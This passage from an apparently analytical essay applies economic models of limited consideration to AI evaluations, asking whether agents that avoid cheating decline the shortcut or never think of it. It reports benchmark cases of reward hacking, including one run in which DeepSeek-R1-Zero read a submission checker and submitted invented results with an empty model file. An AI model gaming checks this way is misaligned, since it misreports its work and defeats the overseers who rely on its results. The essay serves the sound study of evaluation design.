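A comparison of two related DeepSeek models shows how hard these effects are to separate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, with shortcuts available. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of its evaluations and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The models share an architecture and the first stage of training. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

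R1-Zero may have used shortcuts more often than V3 (in 13.9% of evaluations, compared with 0.6%) because it became more willing to use them or because it became better at thinking of them. If only its ability to think of shortcuts changed, both models would be equally likely to use a shortcut they had considered. That likelihood must be at least 13.9%, because R1-Zero cannot have considered shortcuts in more than 100% of evaluations. V3 would then have considered shortcuts in at most 0.6 ÷ 13.9, or about 4.3%, of its evaluations. If only willingness changed, both models would have considered shortcuts equally often, in at least 13.9% of evaluations, and V3 would have used at most about 4.3% of those it considered.

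Measuring how often V3 considers shortcuts could therefore rule out at least one of these simple explanations. New ideas alone could not account for the gap if that rate were above 4.3%, and new willingness alone could not if it were below 13.9%. These limits are rough because the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which V3 took shortcuts runs from 0.1% to 2.6%. Thaman's benchmark records what agents did, not how often they considered shortcuts.

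The two models took different kinds of shortcut, which hints that they may have noticed different options. V3 mostly read answers from files that happened to be nearby, while R1-Zero more often skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. A model that had not read the checker in the same way would have had no such plan to reject. But R1-Zero may also have been more willing to read the checker in search of a way to avoid the work.

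Reasoning traces also do not settle whether an agent noticed the option it did not take. Among models that exposed their reasoning, 72% of shortcut episodes included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. But, as in *BAITBENCH*, the figure covers only runs in which the agent took the shortcut.

Thaman also created harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but left the available shortcuts unchanged. V3's rate rose to 3.9%, R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, although that last change was not statistically significant by itself. Thaman's explanation is that agents take a shortcut when it is simpler than the honest solution. Agents might prefer the shortcut because honest work now takes more effort. They might also be more likely to find it, because the median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls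 to 23, which gave them more time to come across a shortcut and more reason to keep looking.

Both changes probably contributed to the gap between V3 and R1-Zero. If R1-Zero's training rewarded any successful shortcuts, it would have made the model more likely to think of them and more willing to take them.

### When values decide what comes to mind

Training can change an agent's values and its ideas at the same time, even if the two are separate. They may not be separate, because values may help determine which ideas occur to the agent, as Kalis and colleagues argue.

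The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) introduces research by Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman with the example of a hungry office worker who sees a candy bar on a colleague's desk. For many people, the first response may be that taking it isn't possible at all, rather than that stealing is wrong or that someone might notice. Phillips and Cushman asked participants whether various actions were possible, and made some answer quickly. According to TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, people in a hurry called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with time to reflect rarely did. Time pressure made no real difference for ordinary actions such as taking a taxi. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the effect for immoral actions.

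TheScienceBreaker suggests that the error is often useful, because immoral actions are seldom good solutions and ignoring them shortens the search. The experiment is indirect evidence for this, because participants had just read a description of the action and so had it in mind when they called it impossible. People who quickly dismiss a theft as impossible may also be slow to think of it unprompted, but the experiment did not test that.

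In Neuroscience News' *The Impossibility of Immorality*, Phillips suggests that people anticipate others' bad behaviour using a different way of thinking from the one they use to come up with their own options, since never expecting harm from others would be a terrible idea. Similarly, an AI agent might be good at spotting another agent's cheating but not think to cheat itself.

*The Origins of Options* (Smaldino and Richerson, 2012) argues that people's goals and commitments affect which options they think of. Someone who walks into a restaurant could rob it, but most people never consider this because a general commitment to obeying the law "masks" the option. Goals can also unmask options. A customer who would never normally think of punching a waiter may think of it at once if the waiter has stolen his girlfriend, even if he then decides against it. If AI agents are like this, a change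 in incentives can alter what they think of as well as what they prefer. This would undermine tests that assume the two are independent.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that a person may find some actions unthinkable, meaning that they refuse to entertain them as alternatives, and may regard even weighing them as dishonourable. Harry Frankfurt used "unthinkable" for something a person cannot bring themselves to do. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she cannot. She has considered the option, so her case is closer to restraint than to failing to consider it.

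John McDowell, writing in the late 1970s, contrasted virtue with self-control. A self-controlled person feels the pull of a temptation and resists it, whereas for a virtuous person the reasons to do wrong are "silenced", meaning that they don't count as reasons at all in that situation. A virtuous person may notice that they could steal some money and have no interest in doing so.

### Is trained non-consideration a kind of restraint?

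If a trained aversion to cheating keeps the agent from thinking of B, then strictly speaking it has not considered B. One can still reasonably argue that it deserves credit for restraint.

An agent's values can keep it from thinking of B. Such an agent would have thought of B if its values were different, whereas an agent that merely lacks the right association would not think of B whatever it valued. We tend to trust people who never think of stealing from a friend more than people who consider it each time and decide against it. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes vegans to whom buying animal products does not occur. Buying them is not strictly impossible, but not buying them isn't a choice either, since choosing would require considering the option and discarding it. The paper quotes the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see", and who considered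 seeing clearly a moral achievement. If that is right, an agent's failure to see B as an option could reflect its character as much as an explicit refusal would.

However, an agent's failure to think of B looks the same to an observer when values have nothing to do with it. The agent may have missed B because its training never included a lookup, because A came to mind first, or because it stopped searching early. Unlike the unaware agent, McDowell's virtuous person sees the opportunity and remains unmoved by it. A filter based on values may also not last long. In Phillips and Cushman's experiment, a little time to reflect was usually enough for people to accept that immoral actions were possible, and an agent that reasons for hours has much more time than that.

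The difference matters most when training has changed only how often an agent thinks of an option. Suppose two agents each consider option B in 20% of runs and attempt it in 10% of those, so each uses B in 2% of all runs. Training then cuts how often the first agent considers B to 2%, and how often the second attempts B after considering it to 1%, leaving their other rates unchanged. Both now use B in 0.2% of runs. If something later brings B to mind in every run, the first agent will use it in 10% of runs and the second in only 1%.

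Whether this counts as restraint therefore depends on what the agent would do if it thought of B. If the aversion that keeps B out of mind would also lead the agent to reject it, the term is fair, and the agent may be safer than one that has to resist temptation every time. But if the aversion only works by keeping B out of mind, the agent will behave well only until something reminds it of the leaked answers.

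## What can be learned by changing the incentives?

An evaluator can increase the reward for cheating, without mentioning the leaked answers, to test whether the test-score agent notices that option but declines it. The ordinary method (A) earns 80 points and the lookup (B) earns 100, so a bonus for scores above 95 makes B more attractive without changing the reward for A. If the agent then uses B more often, it was presumably considering B in some of the runs where it didn't use it, unless the bonus itself brought B to mind. If its use of B stays at 2%, the agent may never think of B, may be unable to carry it out, or may object to it too strongly for the bonus to change its choice.

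### Why no bonus is large enough

Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, shows that a bigger bonus does not remove this ambiguity. Allen starts from the standard economic model of choice, in which an option's appeal has two parts:

appeal of option k = u(k) + ε(k)

Here u(k) is the part the analyst knows, such as the points on offer. The term ε(k) covers everything else that matters to the chooser, and it varies from one choice to the next. The chooser takes the option with the highest appeal. If cheating lowers B's appeal to the agent as much as losing 50 points would, then B's appeal is 100 − 50 = 50, and the agent uses A.

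Allen then allows ε(k) to be minus infinity, which means the chooser never takes option k, whatever the reward. The option may be unavailable, not considered or arbitrarily bad. For the test-score agent, these correspond to incapacity, non-consideration and an absolute form of restraint, and all three lead to the same choices at every reward.

Allen proves that bonuses cannot separate restraint from non-consideration as long as the rewards stay within some finite range, even though most restraint would presumably give way to a large enough bonus. Suppose the largest bonus brings B to 1,000 points. An agent that never thinks of B uses A at every bonus, and so does an agent that always considers B but dislikes it as much as losing 10,000 points. Wherever an option is missing from a consideration set, the proof puts it back and gives the chooser a dislike of it too strong for any tested reward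 to overcome. The new chooser considers everything and makes the same choices. If the evaluator raises the bonus to 100,000 points, a larger dislike will again account for the results.

In common statistical models, such as the logit, dislikes this extreme are very rare. An evaluator who fits one of these models may therefore get a precise estimate of how often the agent considered B, but the precision comes from the assumed distribution of dislikes.

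The choices do set a lower limit on the consideration probability, equal to the highest uptake rate at any reward. Suppose that uptake of B goes from 2% to 9% to 30% as the bonus rises. If the bonus changes only B's appeal, the lower limit rises from 2% to 30%. Allen shows that the choices cannot narrow the range of 30% to 100% any further.

At the original reward, the agent considered B in at least 300 of every 1,000 runs but used it in only 20. If the bonus also did not affect its ability to carry out B, then in at least 280 of every 1,000 runs the agent considered B, could have carried it out, and chose something else. Those runs show restraint by the definition used here, although a bonus was enough to overcome it.

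The other 700 runs remain unexplained. Allen finds that if uptake stayed at 30% through a series of ever larger bonuses, the agent could still be considering B in anywhere from 30% to 100% of runs, however wide the finite range of bonuses. We could conclude that the share is exactly 30% only if the rewards had no upper limit and a large enough reward would make the agent choose any option it considered. With a finite range, making the agent consider B in every run could therefore raise uptake by as much as 70 percentage points or not at all. Allen compares the second possibility to offering peanuts to people with severe allergies, who will refuse them even when they know the peanuts are there.

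The choices also don't limit how much the agent would want B in runs where it had not thought of it. An agent that needs a large bonus to use B when it notices B might use it eagerly in other runs if someone pointed it out. But an evaluator who only wants to predict how often the agent will use B at a new reward can ignore this issue, provided that nothing changes what the agent notices. Under that condition, models that assume the agent considers every option give the same range of predictions as models that don't.

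### When the bonus draws attention

The 30% floor depends on Allen's assumption that rewards do not affect consideration. A bonus for scores above 95 could easily violate it, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of scoring above 95. Two very different agents could then produce the same uptake:

| | Original reward | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake of B, both agents | 2% | 9% | 30% |
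| First agent considers B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| First agent takes B once considered | 7% | 30% | 100% |
| Second agent considers B | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| Second agent takes B once considered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the original reward, the first agent turns B down in 280 of 1,000 runs, while the second never turns it down and only searches harder when offered the bonus. If rewards can draw attention, each uptake rate is a floor on the consideration probability only at the reward where the evaluator measured it, and the floor at the original reward falls back to 2%. Assuming a limit on how much the bonus draws attention would raise that floor. The original consideration probability is at least 15% if the large bonus at most doubles how often the agent thinks of B, and at least 10% if the bonus at most triples it.

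The evaluator should state the bonus in the instructions rather than train the agent on it, because training would change both how often the agent thinks of B and how willing it is to use it.

### Factors that should affect only one stage

The evaluator needs to assume here that some factor changes only preference or only consideration, which economists call an exclusion restriction. A bonus is meant to change only preference. Advertising can change consideration alone, as can a cue that mentions an option to an AI agent.

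Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used advertising in this way. In the late 1990s, the 15 largest computer makers brought out about 200 new products a year, and few American households could have known about all of them. Goeree assumed that advertising affected whether a household knew about a computer but not how much the household liked it. In the model, a household's chance of knowing about a computer depended on how long the computer had been on sale, how much its maker advertised in newspapers, magazines, television and radio, and which of these the household followed. Households then chose among the computers they knew about, as in Manski's two-stage model. The data covered 723 computers, which made far too many possible consideration sets to list, so Goeree simulated one for each household.

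The estimated median markup over cost was 19%, compared with 5% in a model that assumed households knew about every computer. A buyer who knows about few computers has fewer alternatives when a seller raises its price, so the market was less competitive than one would expect from the number of products.

Abaluck and Adams question whether advertising only informs people, since it may also make them like a product more. They also doubt the opposite assumption, that price never affects consideration, because a sensible shopper looks harder when there is more to gain. The test-score agent's bonus has the same weakness. Goeree also assumed that households learn nothing about other computers from an advertisement for one. A similar assumption would be doubtful for an AI agent, since learning of one shortcut may well lead it to consider another.

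### Comparing a worse A with a better B

Abaluck and Adams found a way to estimate consideration even when every incentive can affect both whether people consider an option and whether they choose it. Their method compares how people respond to changes in different options.

Suppose that the agent considers every option in every run. If B gains one point, the runs that switch from A to B are those in which A was ahead by less than a point. If A gains one point instead, the runs that switch from B to A are those in which B was ahead by less than a point. When the changes are very small, both groups consist of runs in which A and B are almost tied, and such runs are equally common on either side of the tie. Therefore:

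fall in use of A per point added to B = fall in use of B per point added to A

Economists call this property symmetry. It also holds when C is on the menu, because near-ties between A and B matter only in runs where both are ahead of C. Adding the same number of points to every option also doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the differences between options.

If either property fails, and a point is worth the same in every option, then the agent does not always consider every option. But both properties can hold even when the agent sometimes misses an option. For example, an agent that considers B in 20% of runs whatever the rewards will still respond symmetrically, because in the other 80% it does not respond at all. The method therefore detects limited consideration only when incentives change what the agent considers, and in that case Allen's floor at the original reward does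 not hold.

To go from asymmetry to a number, the researchers need a model of how attention works. In the first of their models, people stick with a default option without looking at anything else, unless the default becomes bad enough to "wake them up". They then consider every option. For the test-score agent, with A as the default:

uptake of B = P(looks beyond A) × P(takes B if it looks)

When A loses a point, both probabilities can rise. When B gains a point, only the second can, because the agent cannot respond to B's reward until it looks. The responses of an agent that has looked are symmetric, so subtracting one response from the other removes them and leaves the change in looking:

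proportional rise in looking per point A loses = (rise in uptake of B per point A loses − fall in use of A per point B gains) ÷ uptake of B

Suppose the agent chooses B in 2% of runs. That share rises by 0.3 percentage points when A loses a point, but A's share falls by 0.1 percentage points when B gains a point. Dividing the difference of 0.2 percentage points by B's 2% share gives 0.1, so the agent looks beyond A about 10% more often for each point that A loses. If it looked beyond A in 20% of runs before, it would do so in 22% after A lost one point.

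This calculation shows changes in how often the agent looks, but not how often it looks overall. To estimate that, the researchers assume that everyone looks once the default is bad enough, then add up the changes between that point and the present. For example, if the agent always looks when A is worthless, and that is five times as often as it looks now, then it now looks in 20% of runs. The assumption can be partly tested, because responses should become symmetric again once the agent always looks.

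In the second model, each option has its own consideration probability, which depends on that option's reward, and the default is always considered. A higher reward for B now makes the agent more likely to notice B. The asymmetry therefore runs the other way, with use of A falling more when B gains a point than use of B falls when A gains one:

proportional rise in consideration of B per point B gains = (fall in use of A per point B gains − fall in use of B per point A gains) ÷ (A's share if the agent never took B − A's present share)

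The denominator is the share of runs that would switch to A if B's reward were too low to be worth taking. Lowering the reward that far is close to removing B from the menu. As in the first model, finding the level requires a further assumption, such as that the agent always notices B once its reward is extreme.

Both kinds of attention can operate at once, and their effects can then mask each other. If each point A loses makes the agent 10% more likely to look around, and each point B gains makes it 10% more likely to notice B, then its responses in a choice between A and B will be perfectly symmetric even if it overlooks B most of the time. Longer menus help because each pair of options provides another comparison. With three options, a combined model has three unknown rates of change and only three comparisons to estimate them from, so none are left to test the model. With ten options,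 there are 45 comparisons for 10 unknowns.

### Tests on students and insurance buyers

In their laboratory check, Abaluck and Adams gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had each of them make 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods sold at the university bookstore. Prices varied at random, and a good was more likely to appear on the screen when its price was higher, much as a shop might put its most profitable products at eye level. Abaluck and Adams then analysed the 7,450 choices as if they did not know which goods each student had seen.

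A standard analysis that assumed students had considered all ten goods estimated their price sensitivity at less than a third of its true size. Students often bought expensive goods because those were the ones they saw, so they appeared not to mind the price. The consideration model estimated a price effect of −0.16 or −0.20, depending on the statistical method, compared with −0.17 from an analysis that used the subsets students actually saw. The model also came close to recovering the rule that linked price to display.

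The standard analysis made one good that rarely appeared look much less popular than the comparison good, although students preferred it when they could see both. The researchers generated the subsets using the rule their model assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can recover attention of that form from real choices, but not that attention usually takes that form.

The researchers then turned to Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. Their sample had 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, each with about 12 plans to choose from, and 94% kept the plan they already had. People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of rival plans. If everyone had compared all the plans, the two should have mattered equally. The exception was coverage for the "donut hole", a gap in which patients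 had to pay the full cost of their drugs. People responded more to this feature in rival plans than in their own. In the model, this is because the coverage caught their attention, making them about ten times as likely to consider a rival plan that offered it.

The model estimates that only 15% of people considered any plan other than their own. Including those who never looked, people considered about two plans on average. An analysis that assumes people considered every plan can explain so little switching only if they disliked changing plans as much as losing $1,224. After allowing for limited consideration, the estimate falls to $287. About three-quarters of the apparent reluctance to switch therefore came from not looking at other plans. Unlike in the laboratory, nobody observed which plans people considered, so the accuracy of these figures depends on the model.

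### A prediction for AI agents

An AI agent may well behave like the insurance buyers, using its usual method and looking for alternatives only when that method fails. If so, it should react more to A getting worse than to B getting better by the same amount.

Suppose the evaluator widens the gap between A and B from 20 points to 40, either by cutting A's reward to 60 or raising B's to 120. The table compares three invented agents that start with the same uptake.

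| Agent | Original rewards (A 80, B 100) | A worse (A 60, B 100) | B better (A 80, B 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always considers B | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Looks beyond A when A disappoints | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Notices B when B pays more | 2% | 5% | 15% |

The first agent responds only to the gap. The other two initially consider B in 20% of runs. When they consider it, they take it 10% of the time if the gap is 20 points and 25% of the time if it is 40. The change that catches their attention also makes them consider B in 60% of runs, so they take it in 60% × 25% = 15% of runs.

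The evaluator can create both conditions without mentioning leaked answers, by announcing that a score of 80 now earns 60 points or that a score of 100 now earns 120. Another condition would add 20 points to both options. The first agent's uptake should then stay at 2%, because the gap between them has not changed. The second agent's uptake should fall, because it should search less for alternatives when A earns more.

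Thaman's harder tasks, which raised shortcut use, are a version of making A worse. But Thaman did not run a matching condition in which the shortcuts were rewarded more. The harder tasks were also longer, so length may have contributed to the increase. Changing the points while keeping the tasks the same would avoid that problem.

The prediction comes from models of human shoppers, and an agent could show the same pattern for other reasons. People often react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, and a language model trained on human writing may do the same. The evaluator can make this explanation less likely by starting each run afresh and stating only the current rewards, so that the agent has no earlier rewards to compare them with.

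### Rewards without a common unit

These comparisons assume that a point is worth the same to the agent whichever option it comes from. Abaluck and Adams make the same assumption about money and acknowledge that it is substantive. It is reasonable for insurance buyers, because a dollar saved on one plan buys as much as a dollar saved on another.

Points in a prompt are just text to a language model, which may give more weight to finishing the task or satisfying the user. It may also give less weight to points it gets by cheating. Suppose a point from B counts for half as much as a point from A. Adding 20 points to B is then worth only 10 points from A, so the agent will react more to a 20-point cut to A, even if it considers B in every run. An evaluator could easily mistake this agent for one that considers alternatives only when A is poor.

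The student experiment offers some reassurance. The researchers also tested a model in which students considered all ten goods but cared more about the price of some than of others. This model can also produce asymmetric responses, but it clearly failed to fit the data. An evaluator with only three options would have far fewer comparisons for ruling it out. The evaluator could instead vary a requirement that takes the same form under every option, such as the number of tool calls, though this works only if the agent cares about saving them. The evaluator could also list both options in the prompt and measure the agent's responses again. If the agent then considers both every time, any remaining asymmetry must come from its values.

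Allen's floor avoids this problem because it depends only on the highest uptake rate. Allen proves that it holds even when the analyst does not know how rewards translate into appeal. So even without knowing what a point is worth to the agent, the evaluator can conclude that the agent considers B in at least 30% of runs, as long as the bonus did not draw its attention to B.

### When values and attention are linked

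Abaluck and Adams also assume that the unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to those on preference. An agent whose aversion to cheating keeps it from thinking of B would violate this assumption. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, relax it by assuming more about preferences. They suppose that choosers differ along a single scale, and that the preference between any two options switches at only one point on it. In their insurance example, the scale is risk aversion. For the test-score agent, it could be tolerance for breaking rules, which may vary from run to run. If the agent prefers B to A at one level of tolerance, it must also prefer B at every higher level.

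In their simplest case there are two options, one of which the chooser always considers. If that option is A, then:

uptake of B = P(considers B) × share of runs tolerant enough to prefer B at the current reward

If the reward can go high enough for the agent to prefer B in every run, the last term becomes 100% and uptake equals the consideration probability. Otherwise, the highest uptake rate is again only a floor on that probability. The calculation fails if consideration can depend on tolerance in an arbitrary way, because there are then two unknowns for each uptake rate. It can still work if the dependence is simple, for example if the agent considers B with one probability below some level of tolerance and with another above it. The response of uptake to a rising reward would then jump at that level, and the size of the jump would give the ratio of the two probabilities.

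An evaluator who can vary each reward separately can learn much more from a menu of three options. Suppose the evaluator sets the rewards so that A, B and C are almost tied in some runs, then adds a point to A and counts how many runs switch to it from C. If B is slightly worse than the other two, whether the agent considered B doesn't affect the count. If B is slightly better, an agent that considered it will take it both before and after the change to A, so only runs that overlooked B can switch. If 4 runs in 1,000 switch in the first case and 3 in the second, the agent considered B in a quarter of the nearly tied runs.

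This holds even if B's reward and the agent's tolerance both affect whether the agent considers B. But the agent must always consider A, and considering B must not affect whether it considers C. To run the test, the evaluator would have to set the reward for reporting failure almost as high as the reward for the ordinary method, and would need an enormous number of runs to distinguish 3 switches in 1,000 from 4.

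Barseghyan and colleagues applied their approach to how people choose an insurance deductible, the amount a customer pays before the insurer covers the rest. They found that preferences and consideration were linked. People indifferent to risk considered each of the safer options about 15% less often than extremely risk-averse people did.

However, rewards may not vary separately. An insurer typically raises or lowers the prices of all its deductibles together, and a change to a test's scoring may likewise affect both A and B. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, avoid this problem by studying people who bought two kinds of car insurance, one for collisions and one for other damage such as theft or fire. The prices of the two kinds varied separately, and the researchers assumed that each person had the same attitude to risk in both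 choices. An evaluator could similarly compare an agent's behaviour on two tasks, but would have to assume that the agent was equally reluctant to cheat on both.

### Assuming only a minimum number of options

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) takes the least demanding approach, assuming only that people consider at least some minimum number of options. Which options they consider can depend on their preferences in any way. An agent that considers at least two of its three options will never take the one it likes least, so taking B would show that B was not its least favorite. But if the agent sometimes considers only one option, taking B may show nothing about its preferences, because an agent that considers only B will take it even if it likes B least.

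The method still works if the agent rarely considers only one option. Suppose it does so in at most 10% of runs and takes B in 30%. B must then be among its top two options in at least 22% of runs, since (30 − 10) ÷ 90 ≈ 22%. If the agent might consider only one option in 80% of runs, the method gives no useful lower limit.

Even under these weak assumptions, the collision insurance choices of more than three in four households could be explained only if they had chosen from a limited set of deductibles, whether because they overlooked some, could not afford them or never received a quote for them. Once the researchers allowed for this, low risk aversion was enough to explain the choices. Yet the 2021 study, which used similar insurance data but assumed that people considered each option independently, estimated that households were strongly risk-averse on average. Two evaluators could disagree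 just as much about how reluctant an agent is to cheat if they made different assumptions about what it had considered.

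## What does taking an option away reveal?

However large the bonus, the agent's choices may be consistent with any probability of considering B from the highest uptake rate to 100%. An evaluator can sometimes narrow that range by removing an option instead. Deleting the leaked answers tests whether the agent keeps using the ordinary method (A) as before, and blocking A tests whether it uses the lookup (B).

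### Deleting an option that the agent does not use

One might expect nothing to happen when an option that nobody chose disappears. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, worked out what an observer can infer when something does happen. They assume that removing an option the chooser did not consider leaves the consideration set as it was. If Γ(S) stands for the options considered from menu S, then:

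Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

A rule that determines which options a chooser notices is called an attention filter if removing an unnoticed option doesn't change which others are noticed. A shopper who looks only at the first page of search results follows such a rule, because a product on page two can be removed without changing page one. So does a shopper who doesn't know that a product exists.

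Suppose an agent always reports failure (C) when all three options are open, but always uses A once the evaluator removes B by deleting the leaked answers. The agent must have considered B when it was open, because removing an option it had not considered would have left its consideration set, and therefore its choice, unchanged. Since it chose C while considering B, it prefers C to B, which counts as restraint if it could have carried out the lookup.

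If the agent uses A both before and after B is removed, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent considered B and rejected it or never considers anything except A. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever a single ranking of the options can explain all of an agent's choices.

Other menus can sometimes show whether the agent considered B. Suppose the evaluator adds option D, which is to ask a colleague for help. The agent still uses A, but switches to D when B is deleted from this longer menu. It must therefore have considered B on the longer menu. If other choices have shown that it prefers D to A, it cannot have considered D when it used A, so adding D did not change its consideration set. It must then have considered B on the original menu too.

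The method can also show that an agent overlooked an option. If removals show that the agent prefers B to A, then whenever it used A while B was available, it must not have considered B.

Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who prefers product x to product y but never buys x when y is in stock. The shopper visits only the first aisle, and y's bulky box keeps x out of it. The shopper buys y when x and y are the only products, so an observer who ignored attention would conclude that the shopper prefers y. With x, y, z and t in stock, the shopper buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the shopper buys x. When z sells out too, the shopper buys t. Removing y changed the choice from z, so the shopper had noticed y and prefers z to it. Removing z changed the choice from x, so the shopper had noticed z and prefers x to it. The shopper therefore prefers x to y.

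For a language model, the evidence of attention may be weaker than it looks. If an agent reports failure only when the leaked answers are present, the file clearly affected it. But the agent may have concluded that the test was compromised and treated the file as a fault to report, without ever considering whether to use it.

### Closing off the ordinary method

The attention filter describes a chooser that does the same thing every time it faces the same menu. The test-score agent uses B in 2% of runs, so it needs a model with chance in it. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*, provide the one mentioned earlier, in which each option has a fixed consideration probability γ, independent of the other options:

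p(a) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(c)), multiplied over every option c that the chooser prefers to a

The chooser takes option a when it considers a and nothing it likes better. If it considers nothing, it takes a default, which for the test-score agent can be reporting failure.

Two agents with opposite preferences can produce the same record on the full menu:

| | Agent that prefers A | Agent that prefers B |
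|---|---|---|
| Considers A | 90% | 91.8% |
| Considers B | 20% | 2% |
| All options open | A 90%, B 2%, C 8% | A 90%, B 2%, C 8% |
| A removed | B 20%, C 80% | B 2%, C 98% |
| B removed | A 90%, C 10% | A 91.8%, C 8.2% |

The agent that prefers A uses B only when it considers B and overlooks A, which happens in 20% × 10% = 2% of runs. Without A, it uses B whenever it considers B, which is in 20% of runs. The agent that prefers B already uses B whenever it considers it, so removing A makes no difference. If both agents considered B in every run with A still available, the agent that prefers A would use B in 10% of runs and the other would use it in all of them. An evaluator who looked only for a rise in cheating after A was removed might miss this and think the agent that prefers A was more dangerous.

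Deleting B can also distinguish the agents, because it raises the use of A only if the agent prefers B. However, the rise is only from 90% to 91.8%, and an evaluator would need nearly 4,000 runs on each menu to detect it reliably. About 50 runs with A removed would be enough to tell 20% from 2%.

Failure reports provide another estimate. In this model, the agent reports failure only when it has considered nothing else, so:

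γ(B) = 1 − (failure rate with B on the menu ÷ failure rate without B)

For the agent that prefers A, this gives 1 − 8/10 = 20%. The evaluator does not need to know which option the agent prefers. But real agents also report failure when they try A and it does not work, and those reports would distort the estimate.

The calculation does not work for an agent that would rather report failure than cheat. Suppose it always considers C and ranks C above B. It then never uses B, whether or not A is available, and deleting B does not change how often it reports failure. Its consideration probability for B could be anything from 0% to 100%, so these removal tests cannot distinguish an agent that always notices B and declines it from one that never notices B. Removing C as well might reveal the difference, but an agent can usually stop work even if nobody has offered that as an option.

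### Why the same change can mean opposite things

Suppose deleting B changes how often the agent uses A. Under the attention filter, an agent that used A and switched to something else after the deletion must prefer A to B. Under Manzini and Mariotti's model, any change in how often the agent uses A means it prefers B to A.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what removing an option does. In Manzini and Mariotti's 2012 working paper, which sets out the removal test in detail, deleting B removes a competitor and leaves attention to everything else unchanged, so A can become more likely to be chosen but never less likely. Under an attention filter, deleting an option the agent had considered can lead it to notice a better one, so A can become less likely to be chosen. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its existence, because a decrease is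 inconsistent with the first model.

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, found a weaker assumption that covers both cases. Removing an option must not reduce the probability of any consideration set that did not contain it. For example, deleting B cannot make the agent less likely to consider A alone. If the agent nevertheless uses A less often, the lost uses must come from runs in which it considered both A and B and chose A. The fall is also a lower limit on how common those runs were:

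share of runs in which the agent considered B and chose A ≥ use of A with B on the menu − use of A without B

If deleting B reduces the use of A from 90% to 80%, the agent considered B and chose A in at least 10% of the original runs. This is the closest a removal test comes to measuring restraint directly, but the evaluator still has to check that the agent could have done the lookup.

The conclusion that a rise in B's uptake shows a preference for A depends on Manzini and Mariotti's assumption that considering A does not make considering B any more or less likely. Suppose instead that an agent prefers B but considers only A in 90% of runs, only B in 2%, and neither in 8%. If the last two possibilities keep their relative weights when A is removed, the agent then considers B in 20% of runs. Its uptake of B rises from 2% to 20%, exactly as it does for the agent that prefers A.

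### When a smaller menu frees attention

Removing A could also leave the agent more attention for B. The chess players in Bilalić and colleagues' study all found the shorter win once the familiar solution stopped working. If the test-score agent behaves like them, it may consider B in 20% of runs only after A is removed.

*Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) starts from this kind of competition, assuming that adding options to a menu never makes any existing option more likely to be noticed. A chooser may still examine more options in total. For example, if someone inspects 4 products from a list of 10 and 6 from a list of 30, each product's chance of being inspected falls from 40% to 20%.

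Under this assumption, the evaluator can limit the range of how often the agent noticed B on the full menu. As before, the 2% uptake rate means it noticed B in at least 2% of runs. With A removed, B is the best remaining option if the agent prefers it to reporting failure. Such an agent uses B whenever it notices it, so it noticed B in exactly the 20% of runs in which it used it. It cannot have noticed B more often than that on the full menu. If the agent also prefers A to B, it may have noticed B and turned it down in as many as 18% of the original runs, or in none.

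The overload assumption and the random attention assumption can give incompatible readings of the same data. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues offer an example, given here in terms of the test-score agent, with C treated as an ordinary option that it can overlook:

| Menu | Uses A | Uses B | Reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| A and B | 80% | 20% | – |
| A and C | 80% | – | 20% |
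| B and C | – | 50% | 50% |

Removing C cuts the use of B from 30% to 20%, which under random attention implies that the agent prefers B to C. But removing B cuts the use of C (reporting failure) by the same amount, which implies that the agent prefers C to B. An agent with stable preferences cannot hold both, so the random attention model cannot explain the data.

The agent notices B in at least 30% of runs on the full menu. Under attention overload, it therefore also notices B in at least 30% of runs when only A and B remain. It uses B in only 20% of those two-option runs, so it must sometimes notice B and choose A. This means it prefers A to B, and by the same reasoning it prefers A to C.

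Attention overload is a reasonable assumption when options compete in a long list, but working on A may lead an agent to the folder with the leaked answers. If so, closing off A makes the agent less likely to notice B, and the 20% limit no longer holds.

### An experiment with every possible menu

*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these models on 2,135 people. Participants could keep a default of 12 tokens for certain or choose one of up to five lotteries, such as an even chance of 50 tokens or nothing. The researchers used every possible combination of the five lotteries, so they could see the effect of removing any lottery from any menu.

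The experiment also varied how much work it took to consider a lottery. Participants had to add or subtract one, three or five times to work out each prize, while the default needed no arithmetic. Each person saw the same menu at all three levels of difficulty, so any change in their choices was more likely due to attention than to a change in taste.

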